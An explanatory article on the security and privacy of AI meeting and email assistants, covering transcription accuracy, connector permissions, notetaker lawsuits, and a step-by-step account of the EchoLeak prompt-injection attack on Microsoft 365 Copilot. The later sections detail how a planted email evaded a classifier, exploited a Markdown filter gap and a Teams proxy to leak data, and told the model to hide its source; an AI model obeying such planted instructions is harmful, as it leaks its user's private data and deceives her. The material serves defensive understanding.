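# Security of AI assistants that handle meetings and email

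## What can a meeting or email assistant read, and what can it do?

AI assistants for meetings and email are programs built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to the text it receives. An email assistant reads a person's mailbox and sorts, summarises, drafts or sends mail. A meeting assistant records or transcribes a conversation and produces a summary and a list of action items, the tasks that participants agreed to do. Some products do both, and some work as agents, in which the model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model continues from the result, often over many steps.

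These assistants are useful because they can see private material and act on it, which is also why they are a security problem. An assistant can show a confidential remark to the wrong colleague even when nobody is attacking it. It also reads messages, invitations and files from strangers, some of whom may write text meant to steer it.

Priya is a fictional project manager at a company that makes industrial pumps. Her assistant transcribes her meetings, sorts her inbox and adds her tasks to her team's task board.

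### From speech to a task list

When Priya's Monday call with a supplier begins, the assistant captures the audio and a speech-recognition model converts it into a transcript. A step called diarisation then divides the transcript into turns and groups them by voice, under labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Speaker identification replaces the labels with names, for instance by comparing each voice with a short stored sample. A language model corrects jargon and product names, writes the summary, and extracts the action items, each with a description and an owner. Finally, the assistant sends the items to the task board, where "Priya to send revised drawings by Thursday" looks the same as a task that a colleague typed in.

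Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a name misheard early on can lead to a task being assigned to the wrong person. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Otter.ai, which sells a meeting assistant, measured how often current models get these things right. They used language models to invent 160 organisations and generate 570 hours of synthetic English-language meetings, along with related emails, slides and documents. Because they fixed the facts about each organisation in advance, they could score a system's notes against an exact answer.

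Two chains of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini family, processed 238 of the meetings. In the condition with the least input, each chain received only the audio. In the condition with the most, it also received its own notes from earlier meetings, voice samples, lists of names, slides and internal emails.

| Measure | OpenAI: audio only | OpenAI: everything | Gemini: audio only | Gemini: everything |
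|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Numbers and dates recovered | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Technical terms recovered | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Action items with the right owner | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Same speaker, same name across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

(The owner scores do not allow a comparison between the two vendors: the researchers gave the OpenAI chain partial credit for a partly correct name and required an exact match from Gemini.)

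Both chains transcribe most words correctly but do badly at identifying who said what and who is responsible for each task. Often nobody in the recording clearly says a speaker's name, so models working from audio alone guess. In one case, the OpenAI chain assigned a task to "Bevan" from the audio, to "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes, and to the correct person, Devon Ashby, only when it had the full set of company material. Earlier notes alone hardly helped either chain identify task owners. Most of the improvement came from the voice samples and the company's own text.

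This matters for security because it gives a company a good practical reason to let the assistant read more, and much of that extra text is written by other people. The exact figures deserve less weight. Porada and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to real recordings, the invented emails and slides contain no typing errors, and a finding that favours giving company data to note-takers suits a company that sells one. In their check on real speech, extra context also raised the Gemini chain's score for faithful summaries, from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, but the check covered only eight recorded meetings.

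### From an incoming message to a reply

A language model can read only its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces an output. The context consists of the product maker's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any material that software has added. The model can therefore read an email only if its text is in the context.

If Priya asks what the supplier needs from her this week, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and either answers or makes another call. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists 24 functions that the company's assistant Claude can call in a mailbox, including search_threads, which finds conversations, and get_thread, which retrieves the full text of one.

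Retrieval means fetching selected material from a large store and placing it in the context. Some systems search by keyword, while others keep an index of passages and fetch those closest in meaning to the question. Either way, the system, rather than Priya, chooses which messages the model reads. If a stranger's email matches her question well enough, the system places it in the context along with the supplier's.

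To sort mail, the model likewise reads a message, picks a category and calls a function that labels the thread, marks it as spam or moves it to the trash. According to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Claude can trash or archive mail but cannot delete it permanently. Another function on Anthropic's list, create_filter, sets up a standing rule for future mail, so a single call can keep affecting mail long after the conversation ends. For replies, create_draft saves a draft for Priya to review, whereas reply, forward and send_message send mail to other people.

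An assistant can run while its user is away. OpenAI lets eligible ChatGPT users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so the sender in effect decides when the assistant runs. The task pauses if it reaches an action that requires approval.

### What the account allows, and what the assistant asks about

Priya connects her assistant through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a user's account at another service without learning the password. She signs in with Google or Microsoft, sees the permissions the assistant's maker requests, and accepts. The maker then holds a token that works only for those permissions, or "scopes". One scope might let the maker read files in Google Drive but not change them.

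The choice is often coarser than that example suggests. According to OpenAI, an administrator connecting Outlook to ChatGPT first chooses which permissions to request, but can then only accept the whole request or cancel on Microsoft's confirmation screen. One of Anthropic's set-up forms for Google services requests a general Google Cloud scope if the administrator leaves the scope field empty. The same form has a field for the email address of a user the connection should impersonate, which is how it reaches Gmail and Calendar data.

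Approval prompts are separate from scopes. OpenAI notes that changing ChatGPT's permission setting for an app affects when ChatGPT asks for approval but leaves its access unchanged. An assistant that asks every time may therefore hold the same tokens as one that never asks.

The actions assistants may take without approval have changed quickly. An older Anthropic help page told users that Claude could not create or modify emails or calendar events. By 19 August 2026, it could send mail, according to *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive* (Gangwar, 2026). Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards email. In Auto mode, it can do all of these without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic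 warns that the check can miss risky actions. On business plans, the account's owners decide whether members may turn off approval prompts.

OpenAI has a similar range of settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". It offers the loosest setting only for eligible apps or accounts, and warns that supported actions may then run without further confirmation. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* reports that the reviewer had to click "Allow" before ChatGPT sent anything. Google's Gemini, given the same request, replied that it could not send messages, though a chatbot's account of its own abilities is weak evidence of what the product can do.

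### Built in, invited or connected

An assistant's supplier affects who holds the data and how much of it ends up in one place. Some assistants are built into the mail or meeting platform. TechTarget's *Securing AI meeting assistants* lists Zoom, Cisco, Microsoft and RingCentral among the leading vendors of built-in meeting assistants. Such a vendor already carries the customer's calls or stores its mail, and the customer can agree with the vendor on how the data is handled.

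Third-party meeting bots, such as those from Otter.ai, Fireflies.ai and Read AI, request to join a call as external participants, through a calendar connection or OAuth permissions. The recording is stored in the bot maker's cloud. An employee can bring such a bot into a meeting even if the company hasn't vetted its maker. Using unvetted AI tools seems to be common in general. TechTarget cites an IBM study in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work and only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employer. It also cites research by BlackFog, which sells security software, in which 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI where the company had no approved list.

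A user can connect a general agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a mailbox, a calendar, a file store and a chat system at once. Material from all of these can then enter a single context, so a sentence in an email can influence what the model does with a file. Several people can also share one connection. Anthropic warns that when a company adds a shared Google connection to Claude, anyone in a channel where it is switched on can ask for whatever the connected account can see. Anthropic advises using a dedicated account instead of an employee's own.

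It is hard to say how many people have made such connections. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 ordinary users began letting agents manage their calendars, files and browsers. The most specific figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. Its 2026 report, as quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. Fewer had given them access to health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%).

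*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) covers a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI at all. That figure and Menlo's percentages cannot both describe the whole adult population under one definition of an agent. Most likely, Menlo's percentages refer to people who already use AI, or its respondents understood "agent" more loosely. TechRadar's account does not say which group the percentages are based on. Asking a chatbot to write an email is a much smaller step than giving it access to the mailbox, yet PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake* found that only 30.1% of consumers who use AI for personal tasks drafted texts or emails with it in March 2026. The 36% is therefore best not read as a share of the public.

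### Why planted text can work

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions planted in content that it was only meant to process. Engadget notes that the software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, which is the one that concerns Priya. The attacker leaves text on a web page or in an email that the model will later read, and never types anything to the model.

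The weakness arises because the model's context combines the maker's instructions, Priya's question and a stranger's email into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a database command, so a visitor can type a piece of command language and the database will run it.

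A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers to show which parts of the context came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give those parts different weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned a tendency to treat the marked parts differently. Willison is right that nothing in the design enforces the boundary between those parts, but his claim that models cannot take into account where tokens came from once they process them is too strong if it means that training makes no difference.

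### What Priya's assistant brings together

Following a planted instruction is harmless if the assistant has nothing worth stealing or no way to pass it on. Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the user or the product's operator could have written or altered. He applied the term to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed private data to the sender of an email, and argued that any system with all three elements will have the same security problem.

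Priya's assistant has all three. Most of its sources supply the first two together.

| What it reads | Private material there | Who can write into it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Contracts, prices, sign-in codes | Anyone who has her address |
| Calendar | Whom she meets, and why | Colleagues, and outsiders who send invitations |
| Meeting transcripts | Whatever people said | Everyone who speaks on the call, guests included |
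| Shared files and attachments | Drawings, budgets, personnel notes | Anyone with editing rights, or the sender of the attachment |
| Task board | Deadlines, unfinished work | Her team, and the assistant itself |
| Its own earlier summaries | Condensed versions of all of these | The assistant, working from other people's words |

The last row, the assistant's own notes from earlier meetings, is easy to overlook. An assistant that reads these notes will treat them as company records, even though they may include something a guest said on a call.

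An assistant can leak data in other ways besides sending email. Claude's Google connections, for example, also let it create calendar events with a list of attendees and share files from Drive. If Priya's assistant has the same functions, it could put a paragraph from a contract in an event description and invite an outside address, even if its send function were blocked. A link or image in the assistant's answer can also leak data if opening or loading it contacts a server that the attacker controls. Even if every outward route were closed, a planted instruction could still get the assistant to trash the supplier's messages or put a false task on the board.

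## Who gets to see meetings and mail when nobody is attacking?

Priya's Monday call can reach people she never meant to hear it, even if no attacker plants an instruction for the assistant. Someone's software records the call, and a company stores the recording. The assistant emails a recap, the vendor may use the recording to improve its models, and a court may later order someone to hand over a copy.

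Much of what the public knows about these steps comes from recent American lawsuits. The claims in a complaint are one side's allegations until a court has weighed the evidence.

### Who captures the call

Priya can end up in a notetaker's recording without using one herself. If the supplier's sales manager has linked his calendar to Otter's Notetaker, the bot can join their call because it is listed there. Otter claims 25 million users and more than a billion processed meetings, according to the NPR report *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (Michigan Public, 2025). In his lawsuit against the company, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), Justin Brewer of California alleges that the bot typically asks the host for permission to record but does not by default ask anyone else. He also alleges that the bot may join without asking even the host if the host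 has linked an Otter account to Zoom, Teams or Google Meet.

A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes how a meeting bot can spread through a company. One employee grants it access, sometimes just by clicking a single sign-on button. The bot then joins every meeting in that employee's calendar, including ones the employee declined. It emails notes to the other attendees, which prompts some of them to grant it access too.

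Otter's bot appears in the list of participants, but Granola, a rival notetaker, has no bot. It transcribes sound from the user's microphone and computer speakers as people talk. The company offers two ways to tell other participants, a chat message and a video watermark, but both are off by default. Its website has advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns employers that some people now carry recorders built into tie clips, cards or smart glasses. These don't appear on screen either.

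An assistant that listens on the device can also record people who have muted themselves. Isaac Naor, a software designer in Los Angeles, received an Otter transcript that included what the other participant had said about him while she was on mute. He told the Washington Post about it for a 2024 story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets*. Otter's bot records only the meeting's audio, which leaves out anyone on mute. But when a user starts a recording by hand, Otter takes sound from the microphone and speakers. Muting in Zoom stops Zoom from transmitting a person's voice, but other programs can still use the microphone.

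### Who receives the recap

Suppose Priya and a colleague stay on a call after the supplier leaves, to discuss how much more they are willing to pay. If the notetaker is still running and shares its notes with everyone on the invitation, the supplier will get the notes on that discussion too.

In 2024, Otter emailed Alex Bilzerian, a researcher and engineer, a transcript of his Zoom meeting with a group of venture-capital investors. The transcript included their conversation after he had logged off, in which, he said, they discussed their firm's strategic failures and "cooked metrics". The investors apologised, but he dropped the deal. Otter replied that users have full control over sharing and can choose to share transcripts with nobody, or only with colleagues.

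A similar case, involving the notetaker Fireflies.ai, has now reached a court. Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, a New Jersey employer, dismissed the scientist Lindsay Waninger on a video call in February 2025. According to her lawsuit, her managers kept talking after she left, and one of them hoped to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". They had not realised that Fireflies.ai was still recording, and it automatically emailed her a link to the full transcript. She sued for sex discrimination on 12 August 2026. The Legal 500's *Before You Hit “Record”* (2026) notes that her allegations remain unproven. If they are true, the leak gave her evidence she could hardly have obtained otherwise.

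Otter's answer to Bilzerian is correct in that a different setting would have kept the transcript from him. But the person who controls the setting is often not the person it exposes, and many users never look at it, so the vendor's choice of default matters a good deal. Zoom's assistant, AI Companion, sent summaries only to the host by default when the Post looked at it. Hatim Rahman, who studies AI and work at Northwestern University, thought users could reasonably assume that the software would not send people what was said after they left. A vendor could also have the software prompt the organiser to choose whether people who left early get the whole transcript.

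People who arrive late can create the opposite problem, because some assistants answer questions during a call and can tell latecomers what they missed. In September 2025, a Zoom customer described a test on the company's community forum (maxmag, 2025, *security issue with transcript*). Colleagues left and rejoined a call with the AI feature on, and each new arrival could get a summary of the previous ten minutes. Three months later, a Zoom employee replied that the safest approach was to start AI Companion only once everyone had arrived, or to let only the host see summaries. The employee did not dispute the result, though one customer's test does not show how common the problem is. If Priya and her colleague agree on their price limit while they wait for the supplier, they should do it before anyone switches the assistant on.

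### What an assistant finds inside the company

Besides sending recaps to people, an assistant can show old material to someone inside the company who asks a question. It normally searches whatever the user's account has permission to open, and in many companies that is more than anyone intended. A folder of salary reviews that the whole staff can open may sit unread for years because nobody knows where it is. Once an assistant can search the company's files, an innocent question about budgets may bring up a page from that folder.

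Will Andre, now a cybersecurity consultant, found such a file by accident in an earlier job, without an assistant's help. It was a video of his bosses deciding whom to lay off. The meeting software had automatically saved a copy to a server open to the whole company. An assistant that indexed the same server could have found it for anyone who asked about staffing plans, without any software malfunctioning.

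Companies try to limit what an assistant can use with sensitivity labels. When an employee marks an email "Confidential", a data-loss-prevention policy (a rule about what software may do with marked material) is meant to stop the assistant from using it. In early 2026 this failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

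Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reported that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and contacted some affected users to check that it worked. Microsoft later told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide. The fault therefore lasted at least two weeks. The headline of The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* gives a duration of four weeks, and the fault may have begun before any customer noticed it.

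Microsoft's defence was that Copilot gave nobody access to information they "weren't already authorized to see". That is an important limit, because the emails were ones the user had written. Priya's Copilot might have summarised her own confidential emails for her, but the fault did not open her mailbox to a colleague. The label, however, was meant to keep the text out of the assistant's context altogether. Once a confidential sentence appears in a summary, Priya may paste it into an unlabelled report, perhaps without realising that it came from a protected email.

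Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, which competes with Microsoft, drew a broader lesson in The Stack's article: "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push." He has a point about labels, at least, because only the provider's code can enforce the policies that customers write.

### Who may train on the recording

Vendors want recordings because real speech helps them improve speech recognition. Otter states in its privacy policy that it has users' "explicit permission" to train on their transcripts when they tick a box. It also says that it first "de-identifies" the audio, meaning that it removes what would link the audio to a person. Brewer objects that Otter has not publicly explained how it does this, and that the process does not remove confidential information. The second objection would hold even if de-identification worked perfectly,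 because a remark about an unreleased pump can reveal the product even when nobody knows who is speaking.

Granola trains on anonymised data by default on its free and business plans, and each user has to opt out individually, according to the commentary on Mondaq. The company cannot guarantee that it did not use data from before the opt-out, and its privacy policy acknowledges that it cannot extract data from a model once training is complete. Other people on the call who don't have a Granola account have no setting that lets them opt out, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) point out in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*.

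Training is central to the lawsuits, and two laws matter most in them. California's privacy act forbids outsiders to intercept a conversation in transit, and separately requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential one. The federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one participant's consent, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy.

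Four groups of plaintiffs sued Otter in August and September 2025, and a federal court in northern California combined their cases. Otter asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that a party to a conversation may record it and that its Notetaker was an invited participant working as the host's own recording tool. An earlier decision in the same court, *Graham v. Noom*, supported that argument for software that acts only on its customer's behalf. On 13 August 2026 the judge ruled that Otter's case was different because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept the recordings and used them to improve its own products. Otter also argued that its purpose was commercial, so the federal exception for crimes and torts could not apply. The judge disagreed, writing that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive."

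The National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* reports that the judge did dismiss the claims that Otter had broken into participants' computers, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the bot reached any file. The judge also found that two plaintiffs, including Brewer, needed to do more than call their conversations "private" or "sensitive" to show that they were confidential. A third plaintiff met that requirement by describing a call with a medical professional about his health.

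No court has decided that Otter broke the law. In the August ruling, which appears to be the latest in the case, the judge took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and asked only whether they would add up to a violation. Some legal commentary makes the ruling sound more final. Clifford Chance, for instance, writes that the court found that a notetaker "had acted as a third-party eavesdropper". Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) is more exact, stating that the plaintiffs had "plausibly alleged" that Otter used their conversations for its own purposes and could go on to argue that this made it an eavesdropper.

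*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same district on 30 July 2026, will test what happens without a visible bot. The plaintiff lives in Florida and never used Granola. She alleges that another person's copy of the software captured her Teams or Zoom calls, and argues that people who do not know about a notetaker cannot consent to it. Granola had not responded on the merits when the Mondaq commentary appeared, and Bleicher and Landis, writing on 22 October, mention no ruling. The company says publicly that its customers "remain responsible" for working out what notice or consent they need. Its website, *The AI Notepad for back-to-back meetings*, promises users that their notes are "Private by default".

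The Mondaq commentary predicted that the federal claim against Granola might fail, because the appeals court for the region has required an unlawful purpose separate from the recording itself. That prediction looks weaker now that the Otter ruling has let a similar federal claim go ahead, though another judge in the district could still rule differently.

### What a voice reveals

A notetaker can identify speakers by keeping a voiceprint of each person, which is a stored profile of what makes their voice distinctive. In Otter's tests, voice samples helped models assign tasks to the right people, which gives vendors a good reason to want voiceprints. But a leaked voiceprint carries a risk that a leaked transcript does not, because some banks accept a voice as proof of identity and a person cannot change her voice as she would a password.

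Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and to set a schedule for destroying it. *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk* (Braswell, 2026) gives the damages as $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater.

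In December 2025 an Illinois resident, Katelin Cruz, sued Fireflies under this law. According to the National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alleges Fireflies.AI Corp. Illegally Collects Biometric Data from Virtual Meetings* (2025), she alleges that the notetaker analyses and stores every meeting participant's voice. That would include people who have never used Fireflies and so never agreed to its terms. She also claims that the company has no public policy on how long it keeps voiceprints or when it destroys them. A second Illinois suit followed in March 2026. No court had ruled on the merits of the Fireflies cases by the summer, according to the Mondaq commentary written then.

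In the Otter ruling, the judge let the Illinois claims proceed, finding it plausible that Otter's speaker-tagging feature captures voiceprints. Otter argued that the Illinois law did not apply to its conduct, but the judge disagreed because the plaintiffs had been in Illinois during the meetings.

Notetaker companies have been the main targets of lawsuits so far, but Braswell doubts that their customers are safe. A case described in the National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* partly supports his doubt. On 20 November 2026, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that it used an AI tool to record her children's appointments and sent the conversations to the tool's vendor without her informed consent. Her claims rest on wiretap and confidentiality law, not on voiceprints.

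### How long it lasts, and who can demand it

People forget most of what they say in meetings, but a notetaker keeps a searchable transcript that may outlast the customer's relationship with the vendor. The Mondaq commentary warns that when an administrator revokes Otter's access, the data already captured stays on Otter's systems. Priya's company could cancel its contract and still have years of supplier calls on the vendor's servers, unless it got the vendor to delete them.

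The company cannot always delete its own copies either. In American litigation, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents, a process called discovery. Koestel (2026) explains in *AI Meeting Transcripts Pose New Litigation Discovery Risks* that AI transcripts count as electronically stored information, so a company must preserve them like emails once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If Priya's company normally deletes transcripts after thirty days and then gets into a dispute with the supplier, it has to stop deleting any transcripts relevant to that dispute. A short retention period helps only with material the company deleted before the dispute began.

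Conversations between a client and a lawyer are normally privileged, meaning that the other side cannot demand them, but sharing them with an outsider can end the privilege. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports that order and the concern of Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, that a notetaker might have the same effect on a privileged call. Daniels won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. One order about a chatbot does not settle the law on notetakers, but by June 2026 corporate lawyers had begun ejecting them before meetings started, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is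 Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

### Platform, bot or laptop

Much of this exposure depends on where the transcription happens and who keeps the result.

| Kind of transcription | Who holds the data | What others on the call can notice | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the meeting platform | The platform, which already carries the call | Usually a notice or an icon | Recaps and catch-up summaries for the wrong people; faults in the platform's controls |
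| Third-party bot | The bot's maker, as well as the platform | An extra participant | The same recap errors; the vendor's training, voiceprints and retention |
| App that listens on the device and uses an online service | The app's maker holds at least some of the content | Nothing, unless the user gives notice | Training and retention by the vendor; people who cannot object because they do not know |
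| Transcription entirely on the device | The user | Nothing, unless the user gives notice | Theft of the device, later sharing, court orders, lack of consent |

A built-in assistant exposes data to the fewest additional parties, which is an advantage for a company like Priya's. But one provider's mistake can then affect mail, files and meetings together, and the provider can switch features on for everyone. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* accuse Google of switching on its Gemini model for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A court dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, or any concrete harm. They have since amended it. The dismissal was about whether they had a right to sue, so it does little to settle whether Google's defaults were lawful.

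Vendors can also make it hard to tell whether a device only captures audio or also transcribes it. Granola captures sound on the user's computer and says it does not save audio, but it could not train on its customers' meetings without receiving some of their content. With fully local transcription, the speech-recognition model runs on Priya's laptop and the audio never leaves it, so the vendor has no copy of the call to train on. This also avoids the company's own use of recordings, which counted against Otter.

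The other people on the call gain less. Priya can still record them without telling them, and in California she would still need everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A court can order her to produce a file on her laptop as readily as one on a server. The protection also ends once the text leaves the laptop. If the laptop transcribes the call but an online model writes the summary, the transcript goes to that model's provider. If Priya saves the transcript in her team's shared folder, everyone with access to the folder can read it, and so can their AI assistants.

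## How can one email make an assistant leak private data?

An attacker without access to Priya's transcript folder can try to get the transcripts by emailing her instructions for her assistant, which can read both her mail and the folder. For this to work, the email has to enter the model's context, the model has to pick out private data, and the data has to reach somewhere the attacker can read it. Security researchers call the last step exfiltration.

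The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and published the details that June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had several protections in place, and the researchers got past all of them.

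Suppose Priya's company uses the early 2025 version of Copilot, and a rival of her supplier wants to know the highest price she would pay.

### Getting the email into the context

The rival can't type anything into Priya's Copilot, because only employees can use it, but he can send her an email from any address. Copilot will retrieve the email only if it looks relevant to one of her questions, which he can't see in advance.

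The Aim Labs researchers made the email long so that Copilot would retrieve it for more questions. If a retrieval system matches passages to questions by meaning, a short email on one subject will match few questions, but a long email is split into passages that can each match a different question. The EchoLeak email looked like a set of guides to common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding new staff, and repeated the attacker's instructions under each heading. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Aim Labs doesn't report how often this happened, and the researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked internally.

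EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to click on or approve anything, but she did have to use Copilot. In the technical report from Aim's team, the email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss gave a slightly different account to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, in which Copilot reads mail in the background.

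Microsoft's protection at this stage was a classifier, a model trained to spot planted instructions and keep them away from Copilot. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary business email contains many requests to send one thing and keep another confidential, so a classifier has few clues for telling planted instructions apart. Aim Labs adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training classifiers.

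### Picking out the private data

The rival's email is now in the same context as Priya's question and whatever else Copilot retrieved to answer it. If she asked about the supplier negotiations, the context may include the transcript in which she and her colleague agreed their price limit. The EchoLeak instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in the context, whether it came from a file, an email or an earlier part of the chat, so the attacker did not need to know what Priya had.

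The victim's own question brought private data into Copilot's context, so what the attacker got depended on what the victim asked.

Copilot's access controls did not help because they limit Copilot to material that its user may open, and Priya may open her own transcript. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

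Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where outside text makes a model use internal data without the user's consent. The researchers regard this as the clearest warning sign in the attack, because an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use the company's private data. But legitimate emails often refer to other material. Priya's supplier might ask her to check his drawings against last month's specification, and she would want Copilot to look at both. Aim sells a product that detects scope violations, which is a reason for some caution about how clearly the concept separates attacks from normal work.

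### Getting the data out

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers used its answer to carry the data. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can see the full address of every request. If Copilot's answer contains a link to the rival's site with the price limit in the address, the limit will appear in his server's log when Priya clicks the link.

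Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that has more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter caught the usual form but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line, which gave the researchers an attack that needed one click.

They then replaced the link with an image, which a browser normally loads as soon as it displays the page, without asking the user. The variant notation also worked for images, so Copilot's answer could make the browser send out the data by itself.

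At this point one of Microsoft's protections did work. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load content from. The attacker's site was not on the list, so the browser refused to load the image.

The researchers searched the list for a permitted site that would forward the request. A SharePoint service would do so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They also found a Teams service that would fetch content from any address without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed. Microsoft's Teams server then contacted the attacker's site, using an address that contained the private data. A content security policy limits only which sites the browser can contact, so it did not block the server's request.

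The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study, that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft took about five months to fix the problem, which Gruss considered very slow. He told Goldman that the company tried a fix in April 2025 and found further weaknesses in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers did not have to act. Before then, they could have done little to protect themselves, because Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

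Microsoft reported no known exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Gruss also told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers. Microsoft would have had much more evidence to check than a customer, because the zero-click version sent its requests through Microsoft's own Teams servers.

Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind on a major AI product, while Willison describes it as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Both descriptions are reasonable. Putting data in a web address was an old trick, but Aim Labs says earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or could extract only very limited data.

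Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping mail from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal projects, which would block EchoLeak by design. If the rule covered all outside mail, it would make the assistant less useful to Priya, because most of her questions about the drawings need both her files and emails from her supplier, who is an outsider. An exception for known senders would help her, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over the supplier's account. The paper also has a table showing which defences stop which steps of the attack. The two researchers ran no experiments, so they based the table on reasoning from public information.

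### Other ways out

An attacker needs only one way to get data out, so a vendor that blocks leaks through images still has to check for others. An assistant that can browse the web can contact the attacker's site directly, and one that can send email can send the data without putting it in a web address. PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, tested for leaks by email using a sales assistant it built with OpenAI's Agent Builder. The assistant read enquiries from a web form, looked up customer records and sent personalised emails. An instruction planted in one enquiry made it email customers' data to the attacker.

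| Exit | What triggers it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Image with data in its address | The app displays the answer | The app loads no images from outside sites |
| Permitted site that stores what it receives, such as a web form | The app loads an "image" from that site | The vendor permits only addresses that cannot store input |
| Permitted service that fetches other addresses | The app sends the service a request containing the attacker's address | The service refuses outside addresses, or the vendor takes it off the list |
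| Link with data in its address | The user clicks, or software fetches a preview | The app removes links to outside sites |
| The assistant's own web browsing | A tool call | Software outside the model limits which sites the tool can contact |
| The assistant's send function | A tool call, sometimes after the user approves it | The assistant has no permission to send, or can write only to a fixed list of people |

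If an assistant can create calendar invitations or share files, it can leak private data through them, just as it can by sending email.

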